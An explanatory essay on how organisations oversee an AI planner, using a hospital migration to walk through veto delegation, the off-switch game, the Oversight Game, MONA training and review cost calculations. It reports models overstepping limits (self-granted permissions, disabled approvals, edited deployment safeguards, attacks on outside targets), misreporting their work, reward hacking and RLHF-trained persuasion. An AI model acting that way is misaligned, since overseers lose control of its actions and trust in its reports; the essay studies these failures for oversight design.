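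Legislatures sometimes design fallbacks. In its fiscal 2006 homeland security budget, the US Congress set aside $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors, but withheld $160 million of that until its committees approved a spending plan. If the committees had refused the plan, the programme would still have had $180 million.

The director also has to give up the right to do anything else after she refuses a plan. If she can refuse 60 days and then order 50, she will, and the planner will stop revealing the right length. The hospital would need something like a 90-day contract with the old system's supplier that only an approved plan can shorten. This is a strange form of human control, since the director gets more of what she wants by leaving herself almost no choice.

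The general result depends on the planner leaning in a consistent direction. An AI planner that hedges towards typical answers does not, because it proposes too many days when few are needed and too few when many are. A veto then cannot produce some outcomes. In Mylovanov's example of this kind, though, the principal does best by letting the agent choose freely, which a fallback in the middle of the scale achieves. A planner might also aim at the same thing whatever the facts are. For that case, Hu and Lei's *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* finds that a veto is an optimal mechanism if the principal is more averse than the agent to risk from departing from the status quo. A hospital director is often in that position.

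A fallback is not enough to make every rule of this kind hold. The minimum value in delegated search, for example, also requires the director to refuse plans she would rather have than nothing, and her only reason to follow it may be that she will need the rule again.

### Promising not to overrule

If the hospital cannot arrange a suitable fallback, the director might promise to accept whatever length the planner chooses. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The boss can still delegate informally, but the arrangement lasts only while she has more to lose by breaking her promise than by keeping it, which requires repeated dealings.

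The hospital's numbers show how this works. Suppose the planner proposes 60 days and the director knows that 50 are needed. By cutting the period to 50, she avoids a loss of 0.01. The planner then stops giving exact figures and reports only broad ranges, so on every later decision of this kind she loses 0.031 instead of 0.01. If δ is the chance that each decision leads to another like it, she does better to keep her promise when

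0.01 ≤ 0.021 × δ/(1 − δ).

This holds when δ is at least about one third. With a bias of 20 days, overruling the planner saves her four times as much, and δ has to be at least about two thirds. The promise is therefore least reliable with a planner whose aims differ most from hers, and on the last migration the hospital expects to carry out.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also find that a boss's temptation to overrule depends on what she knows. If she cannot see what she would gain by overruling, she has less reason to do it. Better information normally helps an overseer judge plans, but it can also make her promise not to overrule them harder to believe.

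All of this assumes that the subordinate remembers broken promises. An AI planner that keeps no record of past tasks doesn't become less exact after the director overrules it, so she can subtract 10 days every time without losing anything, and she has no need to make it a promise. The case is harder when a vendor trains its planner on corrections from 1,000 hospitals. If directors routinely cut the planner's figures, later versions may learn to inflate them, but any one director contributes only about a thousandth of that change. Each director gains by overruling the planner now, and almost all the later harm from her corrections falls on the other hospitals, so her own future dealings with the planner give her little reason to hold back.

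Handing over part of the decision is more convincing than a promise. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) models a principal who can commit only to who decides what. For example, suppose the hospital must choose how many test machines to buy and how many technicians to hire, and each technician is worth more when there are more machines. The planner aims for too many of both, so it exaggerates the need when the director makes both choices. If she lets it choose the number of machines, she expects it to buy many and hires more technicians than she otherwise would. The planner then has less to gain by exaggerating, so she learns more from its report.

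This trade is worthwhile only if the conflict is mild, the agent tends to overstate, and the decisions reinforce each other. With automatic checks and staff who do the same checks by hand, more of one reduces the value of the other, so sharing control would make the planner's reports less informative.

### When the planner should come back for approval

The director approves a plan as described, but the planner has to carry it out in a hospital that keeps changing. Halfway through the migration, it may discover that the heart monitors on one ward write to the old database. It could skip the ward, build a connection to the new system, or stop and ask.

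Asking every time would be safe but very slow. In the inspection game, an interruption loses 1 unit and harm loses 20, so interrupting is worthwhile if the chance of harm is more than 5%. But the planner would have to estimate that chance, and a planner rewarded in training for finishing would tend to underestimate it. The approved plan should instead list events that staff can recognise in a log and that require the planner to return for approval. The planner might have to return if it needs access that the plan did not list, if the work overruns by more than a week, or if it is about to delete something that the backups don't cover. Any change to the approval process should also require a return.

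OpenAI saw such changes when it simulated 54,218 coding tasks, based on its own staff's work, to see how GPT-6 Astra would behave in use. In one task, the user asked for an hourly helper that would repair failing tests and merge code when certain conditions were met. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission on three connected systems and switched off approval of individual actions. In another, a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 tasks as this serious or worse, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In both examples the model was pursuing what the user had asked for, but it wrongly treated these steps as permitted.

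Stating the limits explicitly seems to help a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet more explicitly. In the subset of runs that the institute examined for this, Astra always considered the scope of the exercise, so the problem was not a lack of awareness of the limits.

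The institute found that Astra also tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but that 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. A hospital's planner could make the same mistake with an out-of-office reply, so the rule for returning should define what counts as an answer and treat silence as a no. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its actions, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

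### GPT-6.1 Astra

A human employee who has kept to approved plans for ten years will probably do so next month. An AI planner's record is less informative, because the vendor may replace the underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the company's own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The institute's 12% shows how much such results depend on the test.

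The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking first. In some tests, it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. That combination is especially bad for an overseer, who relies on the planner's reports to find out whether it kept to the plan.

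GPT-6.1 had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. In the hospital, a planner that gives up whenever a ward's software behaves unexpectedly is useless, but one that works around every obstacle may also bypass the director.

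OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-6.1 exceeded its scope, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was. But the company kept to its standard when that meant missing a planned launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Like the block on edits in Claude Code's plan mode, cutting off access works even if the model does not keep to its limits.

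*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A director who relies on the planner to report that circumstances have changed would therefore want a separate record of the obstacles it met. She should also repeat her tests on each new version before giving it the old one's permissions.

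### Refusing work that is half finished

Even a planner that always comes back for approval may come back too late for the director to refuse. Suppose the new record system will be worth 10 to the hospital once every ward uses it, and the director approves a plan that costs 8. When the hospital has spent 4 and half the wards have moved, the planner reports that the rest will cost 9 instead of 4. The total is now 13, which she would have refused at the start because it is more than the system is worth.

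But the 4 is already gone. From this point, finishing is worth 10 − 9 = 1 to her, while stopping leaves patients' records split between two systems, which costs her 5. She would therefore agree to finish at any remaining cost up to 15. Her fallback has dropped from 0 to −5, which gives the planner power over her, just as submitting a proposal right before the support contract ends would. She can't quickly tell whether the planner found the extra cost honestly or learned in training that low first estimates win approval.

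She could promise at the start to stop if the total exceeded 10. This promise is also time-inconsistent, because when the moment comes she would rather finish. A better remedy is to make stopping easier. If the hospital keeps the old system complete until the last ward has moved, and has tested a way to return to it that costs 2, she will accept a remaining cost of at most 12 instead of 15. She can also ask for stages that are useful on their own, so that stopping after the laboratory has moved leaves a working laboratory. Both measures make the original plan more expensive, and a planner trained to keep costs down may leave them out unless she requires them.

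### Outsiders who know how the hospital decides

Suppliers, competitors and criminals can also adapt to the hospital's approval process. Suppose an intruder is copying 1,000 patient records a minute, and the planner needs the director's permission to disconnect the database. At three in the morning she takes 30 minutes to answer, and the intruder copies 30,000 records. If the planner could disconnect the database without asking, the intruder might copy only 1,000. An intruder who knows the planner needs permission will attack at night, when the director is slow to answer.

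Outsiders can exploit automatic action in a different way. If the planner always disconnects the database when there is a burst of suspicious traffic, someone can disrupt the hospital just by sending such traffic.

A slow or reluctant approver can be an advantage in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator may gain from having limited authority. If the planner cannot agree to pay a software supplier more than £2 million without the director's approval, its refusal to go higher is believable. A planner with full authority could also refuse, but the supplier would have reason to keep asking for more.

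Schelling also explained how delegating a decision can make a threat or promise credible. The delegate may have different incentives, or instructions that are hard to change. In his car insurance example, a private motorist may prefer to settle a claim rather than go to court. But an insurance company has many later claims to consider and needs a reputation for carrying out its threats, so the other side takes its threat to sue more seriously.

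Ransom demands put the director in the motorist's position. Suppose criminals lock the hospital's records and demand £1 million, while restoring them from backups would cost £3 million. Once the attack has happened, paying is cheaper, and criminals who expect her to pay will attack. She could give the decision to a system that always restores from backups and has no means of paying. If criminals know and believe this, they have much less to gain by attacking. The hospital then loses less on average than it would by facing a certain attack and paying the ransom, as long as the chance of an attack is now below one third.

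Delegation can support promises in the same way. A supplier may hesitate to adapt its software to one hospital because the director could demand a lower price once the work is done. If a program releases the agreed payment as soon as the software passes a fixed set of tests, the supplier can safely do the work first.

None of this helps if outsiders believe the director can step in. If she can reverse a ransom policy with one phone call, the criminals can still put pressure on her. But a policy she cannot reverse also applies when the backups turn out to be damaged and paying is the only way to recover the records. And if the delegated decision is an irreversible threat to harm someone else, nobody can stop the system from carrying it out after a false alarm.

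## What gives an AI reason to submit its plans and accept a refusal?

Caps, fallbacks and rules for returning all assume that the planner brings its plans to the director and stops when she refuses. Software can enforce this wherever it controls the planner's tools. Elsewhere, the planner's compliance depends on whether its own aims favour waiting for her answer or going ahead without it. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to go ahead. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off. Researchers have therefore looked for aims that a system would achieve better if a human could stop it.

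### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering one action, worth U to a human. The robot can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. It can also announce the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Only the human knows U, but the robot's sole aim is to make the result as good for her as possible.

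If the robot acts at once, it expects E[U], the average of U over everything it considers possible. If it waits, and the human allows the action only when U is positive, it expects E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be lower than either E[U] or 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or giving up. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the hospital's planner plans to move the pharmacy's records tonight. It estimates a 60% chance that the move is worth +10 to the director and a 40% chance that it is worth −12, because it might clash with a delivery that only she knows about. Acting without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the move whenever it would do harm. Her right to refuse therefore adds 4.8, which is the harm the planner expects her to prevent.

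Suppose she misjudges a fraction ε of good plans and the same fraction of bad ones. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6 − 10.8ε, which is better than acting without it until ε reaches about 44%. If the planner is more confident in its plan, waiting loses its advantage at a much lower error rate.

| Planner's estimate that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
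|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 80% | 5.6 | 8 | 23% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

A planner that is certain which plan is best expects to gain nothing by waiting for a perfect judge's approval, and to do worse if the judge can make mistakes. This holds even if its certainty is unjustified, so an overconfident planner is the hardest to correct.

A single error rate doesn't distinguish between approving bad plans and refusing good ones. If the director refuses a share d of bad plans (her detection rate) and a share f of good ones, the planner in the first row gains 4.8d − 6f by waiting. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but if a reviewer with that detection rate refused only 3% of good plans, the planner would still gain about 0.47 by waiting. If a reviewer refuses at random, d equals f, and waiting for her always loses value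 here. The planner has reason to wait only if the reviewer refuses a sufficiently larger share of bad plans than of good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They give a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car as an example of a human who shouldn't have the off switch. The results on dangerous commands suggest that their assumption is too optimistic for permission requests.

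### What the result depends on

The robot in the game has no bias. Suppose instead that the planner gains an extra k whenever its plan goes ahead, perhaps because its training rewarded finished projects. Acting is then worth 1.2 + k to it, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6 + 0.6k, so it waits as long as k is below 12. Above 12, it would gain even if the bad version of the plan went ahead. If the director misjudges 20% of plans, the limit falls to 6. A slightly biased planner may therefore still submit its plans, and better review makes this more likely.

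Waiting must also do little harm. In the first example, a delay that reduces utility by more than 4.8 removes the planner's reason to ask even a perfect judge. With the weak reviewer, a reduction of 0.5 is enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a planner doubt everything to correct overconfidence makes it less useful. If it ignores good evidence about what the director wants, it cannot tell which of its plans to submit, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

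However, accurate uncertainty shrinks as the planner learns. After 500 migrations, it may predict the director's answer so well that it would learn almost nothing from her refusal. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information about U. If the planner could learn the same thing from the delivery schedule, it might do better to block her refusal, read the schedule and decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

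### When obedience costs value

An AI could wait for a human's answer without always following it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants and sometimes disobeys.

Suppose the director misjudges one plan in five and has ruled on three plans that raise the same question. If her mistakes are independent, the majority of her three rulings is wrong about 10% of the time. A planner that follows the majority therefore makes about half as many mistakes as one that blindly obeys her latest ruling.

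The inference goes wrong if the planner's model of her preferences leaves something out. If the model includes cost and speed but not how tired the night staff are, the planner may dismiss a refusal made for their sake as one of her mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. The robot with extra features still did better than a blindly obedient one, so they recommend erring towards a more complex model.

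They also found that a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the human's orders most probable should nearly always obey her first order, since it has no earlier orders to weigh against it. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than a blindly obedient one. But the director cannot inspect the planner's model to see whether it includes the night staff. She also loses her veto if the planner may overrule her refusal based on her past decisions.

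### A planner that knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the other conditions favourable: the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and the AI has exactly her goal. The AI still sometimes does better to act without asking. In cheap talk, by contrast, the problem arises because a biased planner can gain by distorting its reports.

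In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
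| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects −1 on version 1.0 and refuses, but expects +2 on version 2.0 and agrees. The average over all cases is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average and only −1 at worst. When the assistant does ask, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she agrees only on version 2.0. The assistant now bypasses her half the time, but the average payoff, which they share, rises to 7/4.

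If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, always asking would be worth 2, the best possible result. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI loses nothing by always deferring if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human already knows it. This is a reason for the hospital to want plans that its director can fully understand, even from an unbiased planner.

Giving the user better but still incomplete information can lead the assistant to ask her less often. In another version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant does best by always asking. When she sees the full number, it does best by running one of its two kinds of code without asking. Her better information lets the assistant ask only about the kind of code where her knowledge matters most.

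Better communication can have the same effect. Suppose the hospital's planner has one of three repair scripts, and the director knows which of four set-ups a ward uses. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The values below come, with slight changes, from an example by Garber and colleagues.

| Ward's set-up | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| X | −10 | 5 | −1 |
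| Y | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the planner can ask but cannot say which script it has, it does best by always asking. The director agrees only for set-up Z, and the average value is 2.50. Running script 3 without asking would lower the average to 2.46.

Now suppose the planner can add one of two code words to its question. If it always asked, two scripts would have to share a word, and the best average would be 3.25. It can average 3.29 by running script 3 without asking and using the words to distinguish scripts 1 and 2, where a wrong answer does the most harm. With a third word, it could name every script, so it would go back to always asking and average 3.46.

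The gap between 3.25 and 3.29 is tiny, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also point out that the shared measure may omit things the human cares about. If the director wants to know which scripts run on her wards, the table doesn't include that wish, and a planner that maximises the table's values would ignore it. A hospital that cares about being asked has to write that into the planner's instructions or enforce it with software.

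### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated decisions in which both sides save effort when the AI doesn't ask. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action. A control layer on top of the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can change or stop the action only if the control layer asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead as proposed.

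Their main guarantee concerns an AI that switches from asking to acting at some step. Under two assumptions, a switch that does not make the AI worse off cannot make the human worse off either. The first assumption is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*. This means that one shared quantity, the potential Φ, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Each payoff then has two parts:

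AI's payoff = Φ + a part that depends only on the human's behaviour

Human's payoff = Φ + a part that depends only on the AI's behaviour

The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call *ask-burden*, is that the human's separate part does not fall when the AI asks less. If the AI gains 2 by acting instead of asking, Φ must have risen by 2, because the human's behaviour has not changed. Since the human's separate part has not fallen, the human also gains at least 2.

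The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each act of oversight. The guarantee then follows because anything that helps one player helps the other equally. The hospital can use this result to design a planner's incentives, but the result doesn't show that a planner already has them.

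The guarantee weakens quickly when rewards differ. If each player's reward at each step can differ from a common reward by up to κ, a switch that benefits the AI can cost the human up to

4κ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before it. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 40. In one of their experiments, the penalty for an unsafe action was 50 and a question cost 0.1. A difference no larger than the cost of one question could therefore, in the worst case the bound allows, cost the human almost as much as an unsafe action.

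In that experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After training, the pair crossed without touching lava, and both sides' intervention rates had fallen from about 50% of steps to 28%.

A second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as an instruction to place a first trade that didn't say what to buy. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. But the human was also played by a language model, which was rewarded in training for overseeing at the risky steps. A real director gets tired, and no designer has marked the risky steps of her migration in advance.

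By design, the human in the game cannot intervene when the AI chooses to act, unlike in Claude Code's plan mode. A hospital that can list unsafe actions precisely enough to penalise them could often block them in software instead.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

These games start with a planner that already has suitable aims. A developer has to train those aims into the planner, and what the developer rewards affects whether the planner treats a refusal as an obstacle.

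In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. An approval-directed agent picks the action it expects its overseer would rate most highly if she considered it at length, whereas a goal-directed agent picks the action with the best expected outcome.

Suppose the director has refused to let the planner move the pharmacy. A goal-directed planner might look for another way to get the same result, such as moving the pharmacy's records as part of the laboratory's. An approval-directed planner would estimate how she would rate that trick, and she would presumably rate it badly. It accepts the refusal because she would also disapprove if it carried on regardless. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be unsure of what is good for her in order to accept.

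Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method and test it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. At step t, the system learns to choose the action that maximises the expected value of

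r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at that step and γ again discounts later ones. MONA replaces all the later terms with a forecast:

r_t + A_t.

Here A_t is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. The planner can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways she expects to help.

Suppose the planner writes the test that a migration must pass, then carries out the migration. An easy test earns 0.5 from the overseer and leads to a later score of 1.0. A thorough test earns 0.8 and leads to a later score of 0.6. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two scores, so the planner learns to write easy tests, which total 1.5 rather than 1.4. Under MONA, only the overseer's score counts toward the choice of test, so the planner learns to write thorough ones. The overseer doesn't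 have to notice that easy tests are a trick, as long as she considers thorough ones more useful.

Ordinary training can reward a step that helps a refused project continue if the project later scores well. MONA rewards that step only if the overseer approves of the step itself.

### What MONA gained and lost in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, a language model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained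 with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made each loan decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on nationality even though the rewritten text did not mention it. After MONA, they did not, and the model scored lower than with ordinary training but about as well as it could without breaking the rule against using nationality.

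The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice. When the overseer's forecasts were noisier, the agent had to learn from actual rewards over more steps to do the job well, which made it more likely to block the camera.

These experiments were small, and the researchers built a multi-step trick into each one. In the programming task, they told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good to learn much. The results show that MONA can remove the incentive for such tricks, but they don't show how often the tricks would arise in a hospital's planner.

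MONA can also lose performance that people would want to keep. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have predicted its value. A planner trained with MONA might never learn an unusual order for moving the wards that works far better than it looks. Farquhar and colleagues see the method as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting bad behaviour is usually enough.

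When overseers use results to improve the forecasts behind their training rewards, they can bring back much of the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans by having a fixed copy of the model complete each decision and using its score as the approval. The decisions again depended on nationality. A trial migration can help the director judge one plan, but the vendor recreates the problem if it uses the results of such trials as training rewards.

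Liang and colleagues (2025) show overseers the simulated consequences of an AI's answer before asking for a rating, so that the AI gains less by telling people what they want to hear. This exposes answers that only sound good, but a system rated this way could learn to arrange consequences that only look good. Hiding the consequences prevents this, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is safer to do so and to find other ways of catching answers that merely please. Their experiments did not test this combination.

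### Training a planner to look right

The main objection to training on approval is that a planner can earn approval with a plan that only looks right. MONA does not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the planner still has an incentive to influence the current approval. They recommend making each step the largest the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the director approves a twelve-week migration all at once, the whole plan counts as one step, and MONA offers no protection against a misleading plan.

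Suppose a vendor can train its planner to write either plain or polished plans. Plain plans are right 80% of the time, and directors approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Polished plans are right only 70% of the time, but directors approve 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| Style | Share that is right | Share that directors approve | Share of approved plans that is wrong |
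|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 78% | 8% |
| Polished | 70% | 87.5% | 24% |

Training on approval favours the polished style, and the vendor's own figures would show an improvement even though the share of approved plans that were wrong had tripled. This happens if the planner just produces more of whatever people approved. It doesn't need a goal of deceiving anyone, and nobody has to intend the result.

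In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people with limited time check answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The answers came from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and about 18 points on the programming tasks.

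Models have improved greatly since then, so they have fewer wrong answers to make look right. But the incentive to do so remains wherever reviewers cannot see everything. Garber and colleagues cite Lang and colleagues (2024), who showed that when people see only part of what an AI does, training it on their ratings can lead it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. The 2025 programming experiment in *MONA* shows a related failure with an AI grader in place of a person. The grader correctly found nothing wrong with the tests it saw, because the problem was what they left out.

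Training that makes plans persuasive also weakens the planner's reason to submit them. In the pharmacy example, the planner gains 4.8d − 6f by waiting for the director, where d is her detection rate and f is the share of good plans she refuses. When she reviews plain plans, d is 70% and f is 10%, so the planner gains 2.76. When she reviews polished plans, d is 30% and f is 5%, and the gain falls to 1.14. A planner that shared her goal would learn less from her refusals of polished plans than of plain ones, so a shorter delay would be enough to make it go ahead without her.

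A vendor can look for this problem by having experts check a random sample of approved plans against what happened when hospitals carried them out, much as the separate tests exposed the bad code. If a growing share of approved plans turn out to be wrong, the planner's persuasiveness is growing faster than its accuracy. The vendor should keep these results out of the planner's rewards, since a planner trained on them could learn to influence what the experts find.

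## Which decisions should stay with the human?

A hospital that checks approved plans against what happened afterwards also learns how many of the planner's plans are bad and how many of the bad ones reviewers catch. It needs both numbers, among others, to decide which plans a human should review.

### When a review is worth its cost

The hospital can sort its decisions into classes, such as replacing label printers or moving a ward's records, and make the same calculation for each class. Reviewing every plan in a class pays when

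share of bad plans × detection rate × loss > reviewer's time + delay + cost of good plans refused.

The loss from a bad plan is how much worse it is to carry it out than to refuse it. Suppose 2% of a hospital's plans are bad and the loss on each is 10,000. Each review costs 30 for the reviewer's time and 10 for the delay. The reviewer also refuses 5% of the good plans, and replacing each one costs 200, which adds an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.8 per review. The average total cost of a review is 49.8.

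If the reviewer catches half the bad plans, a review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 on average, so it is worth doing. If she catches only 13.6% of them, it saves 27.2 and is not worth doing. That is the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The table also includes a specialist who catches 90% but whose time is worth 150.

| Detection rate | Loss from a bad plan | Saved per review | Cost per review | Net gain |
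|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 100 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| 13.6% | 10,000 | 27.2 | 49.8 | −22.6 |
| 90% (specialist) | 10,000 | 180 | 169.8 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 49.8 | 950.2 |
| 13.6% | 100,000 | 272 | 49.8 | 222.2 |
| 90% (specialist) | 100,000 | 1,800 | 169.8 | 1,630.2 |

At a loss of 10,000, the break-even detection rate is 24.9%, and the specialist is worth less than the ordinary reviewer because the extra problems she catches are worth less than the cost of her extra time. At a loss of 100,000, even the weak reviewer is worth having, but the specialist is worth about seven times as much.

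The answer also depends on how the hospital groups plans into classes. Suppose 90 of 100 plans would each lose 100 if they were bad, and the other ten would each lose 99,100. The average loss is 10,000, so a hospital that treated the plans as one class would review all 100, for a net gain of 5,020. If it reviewed only the ten dangerous plans, its net gain would be 9,412.

### What the calculation leaves out

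The formula doesn't account for what other checks have already caught. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. If people also rejected only about 5% of the bad plans that a check had missed, and the check had already removed 89% of the bad plans, human review would save only about 11 per plan, even if each bad plan caused a loss of 100,000.

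Errors can also be correlated across hospitals. If 1,000 hospitals each carry out one plan a month from the same planner, a 2% failure rate could mean that 20 hospitals fail every month, or that all 1,000 fail together in one month out of 50. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case no hospital can send its patients to a neighbour.

As in the cheap-talk model, averages are a poor guide to irreversible harm. Staff may also reasonably refuse to weigh a patient's death against an hour of the director's time. For decisions that could cause such harm, the hospital can set a maximum acceptable risk and require enough review to stay below it.

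Review also keeps people in practice. In the Google DeepMind framework *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero warn that people who hand over routine work may lose the ability to judge it, even though they remain responsible for the hardest cases. A hospital whose reviewers caught 30% of bad plans might stop reviewing because the gain was small. If a year without practice lowered their detection rate to 20%, a new calculation would show that review wasn't worthwhile, but the decision to stop would have caused that result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an AI would otherwise do, and asking experts to write down the reasons for their judgements.

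Some people may want a human to decide even when a machine would decide more accurately. A nurse who loses her post may want to put her case to someone who can change the outcome and has to answer for it. An approver who signs everything doesn't give her that chance. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who has no meaningful control over the result and whom an organisation includes mainly to absorb the blame.

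Finally, the formula assumes that the planner proposes the same plans whether or not a human will review them. But the prospect of review can deter bad plans, or it can distort the proposals, as in Dessein's model of vetoes.

### Reversible steps, emergencies, values and expertise

If staff can restore a ward's printers in an hour, a bad printer plan might lose only 500. Reviewing it would save 5 and cost 49.8, so the hospital should skip the review and monitor the results after the planner acts. This works only if someone notices the fault while staff can still undo it. A migration that silently drops allergies from the records may be reversible on the first day but not after doctors have prescribed from those records for six weeks.

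A mostly reversible plan may contain one step that can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter control of steps such as deleting a database, making a financial trade or sending an external email. They would let an AI system hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. The hospital's director could approve the migration now but wait to decide whether to delete the old database until every ward has used the new system for a month.

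In an emergency, the harm from waiting for a human usually outweighs everything else. In the earlier example of an intruder copying 1,000 records a minute, waiting for the director exposed another 29,000 records. Suppose each record is worth 1 to the hospital, one alarm in five is false, and disconnecting the database for a false alarm loses 5,000. A director who never made a mistake would save an average of 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000 per alarm, but the wait would lose an average of 0.8 × 29,000 = 23,200. She should therefore make the decision once, in advance, while she has time to think, by setting the conditions under which the planner may disconnect the database. She should then review each case afterwards.

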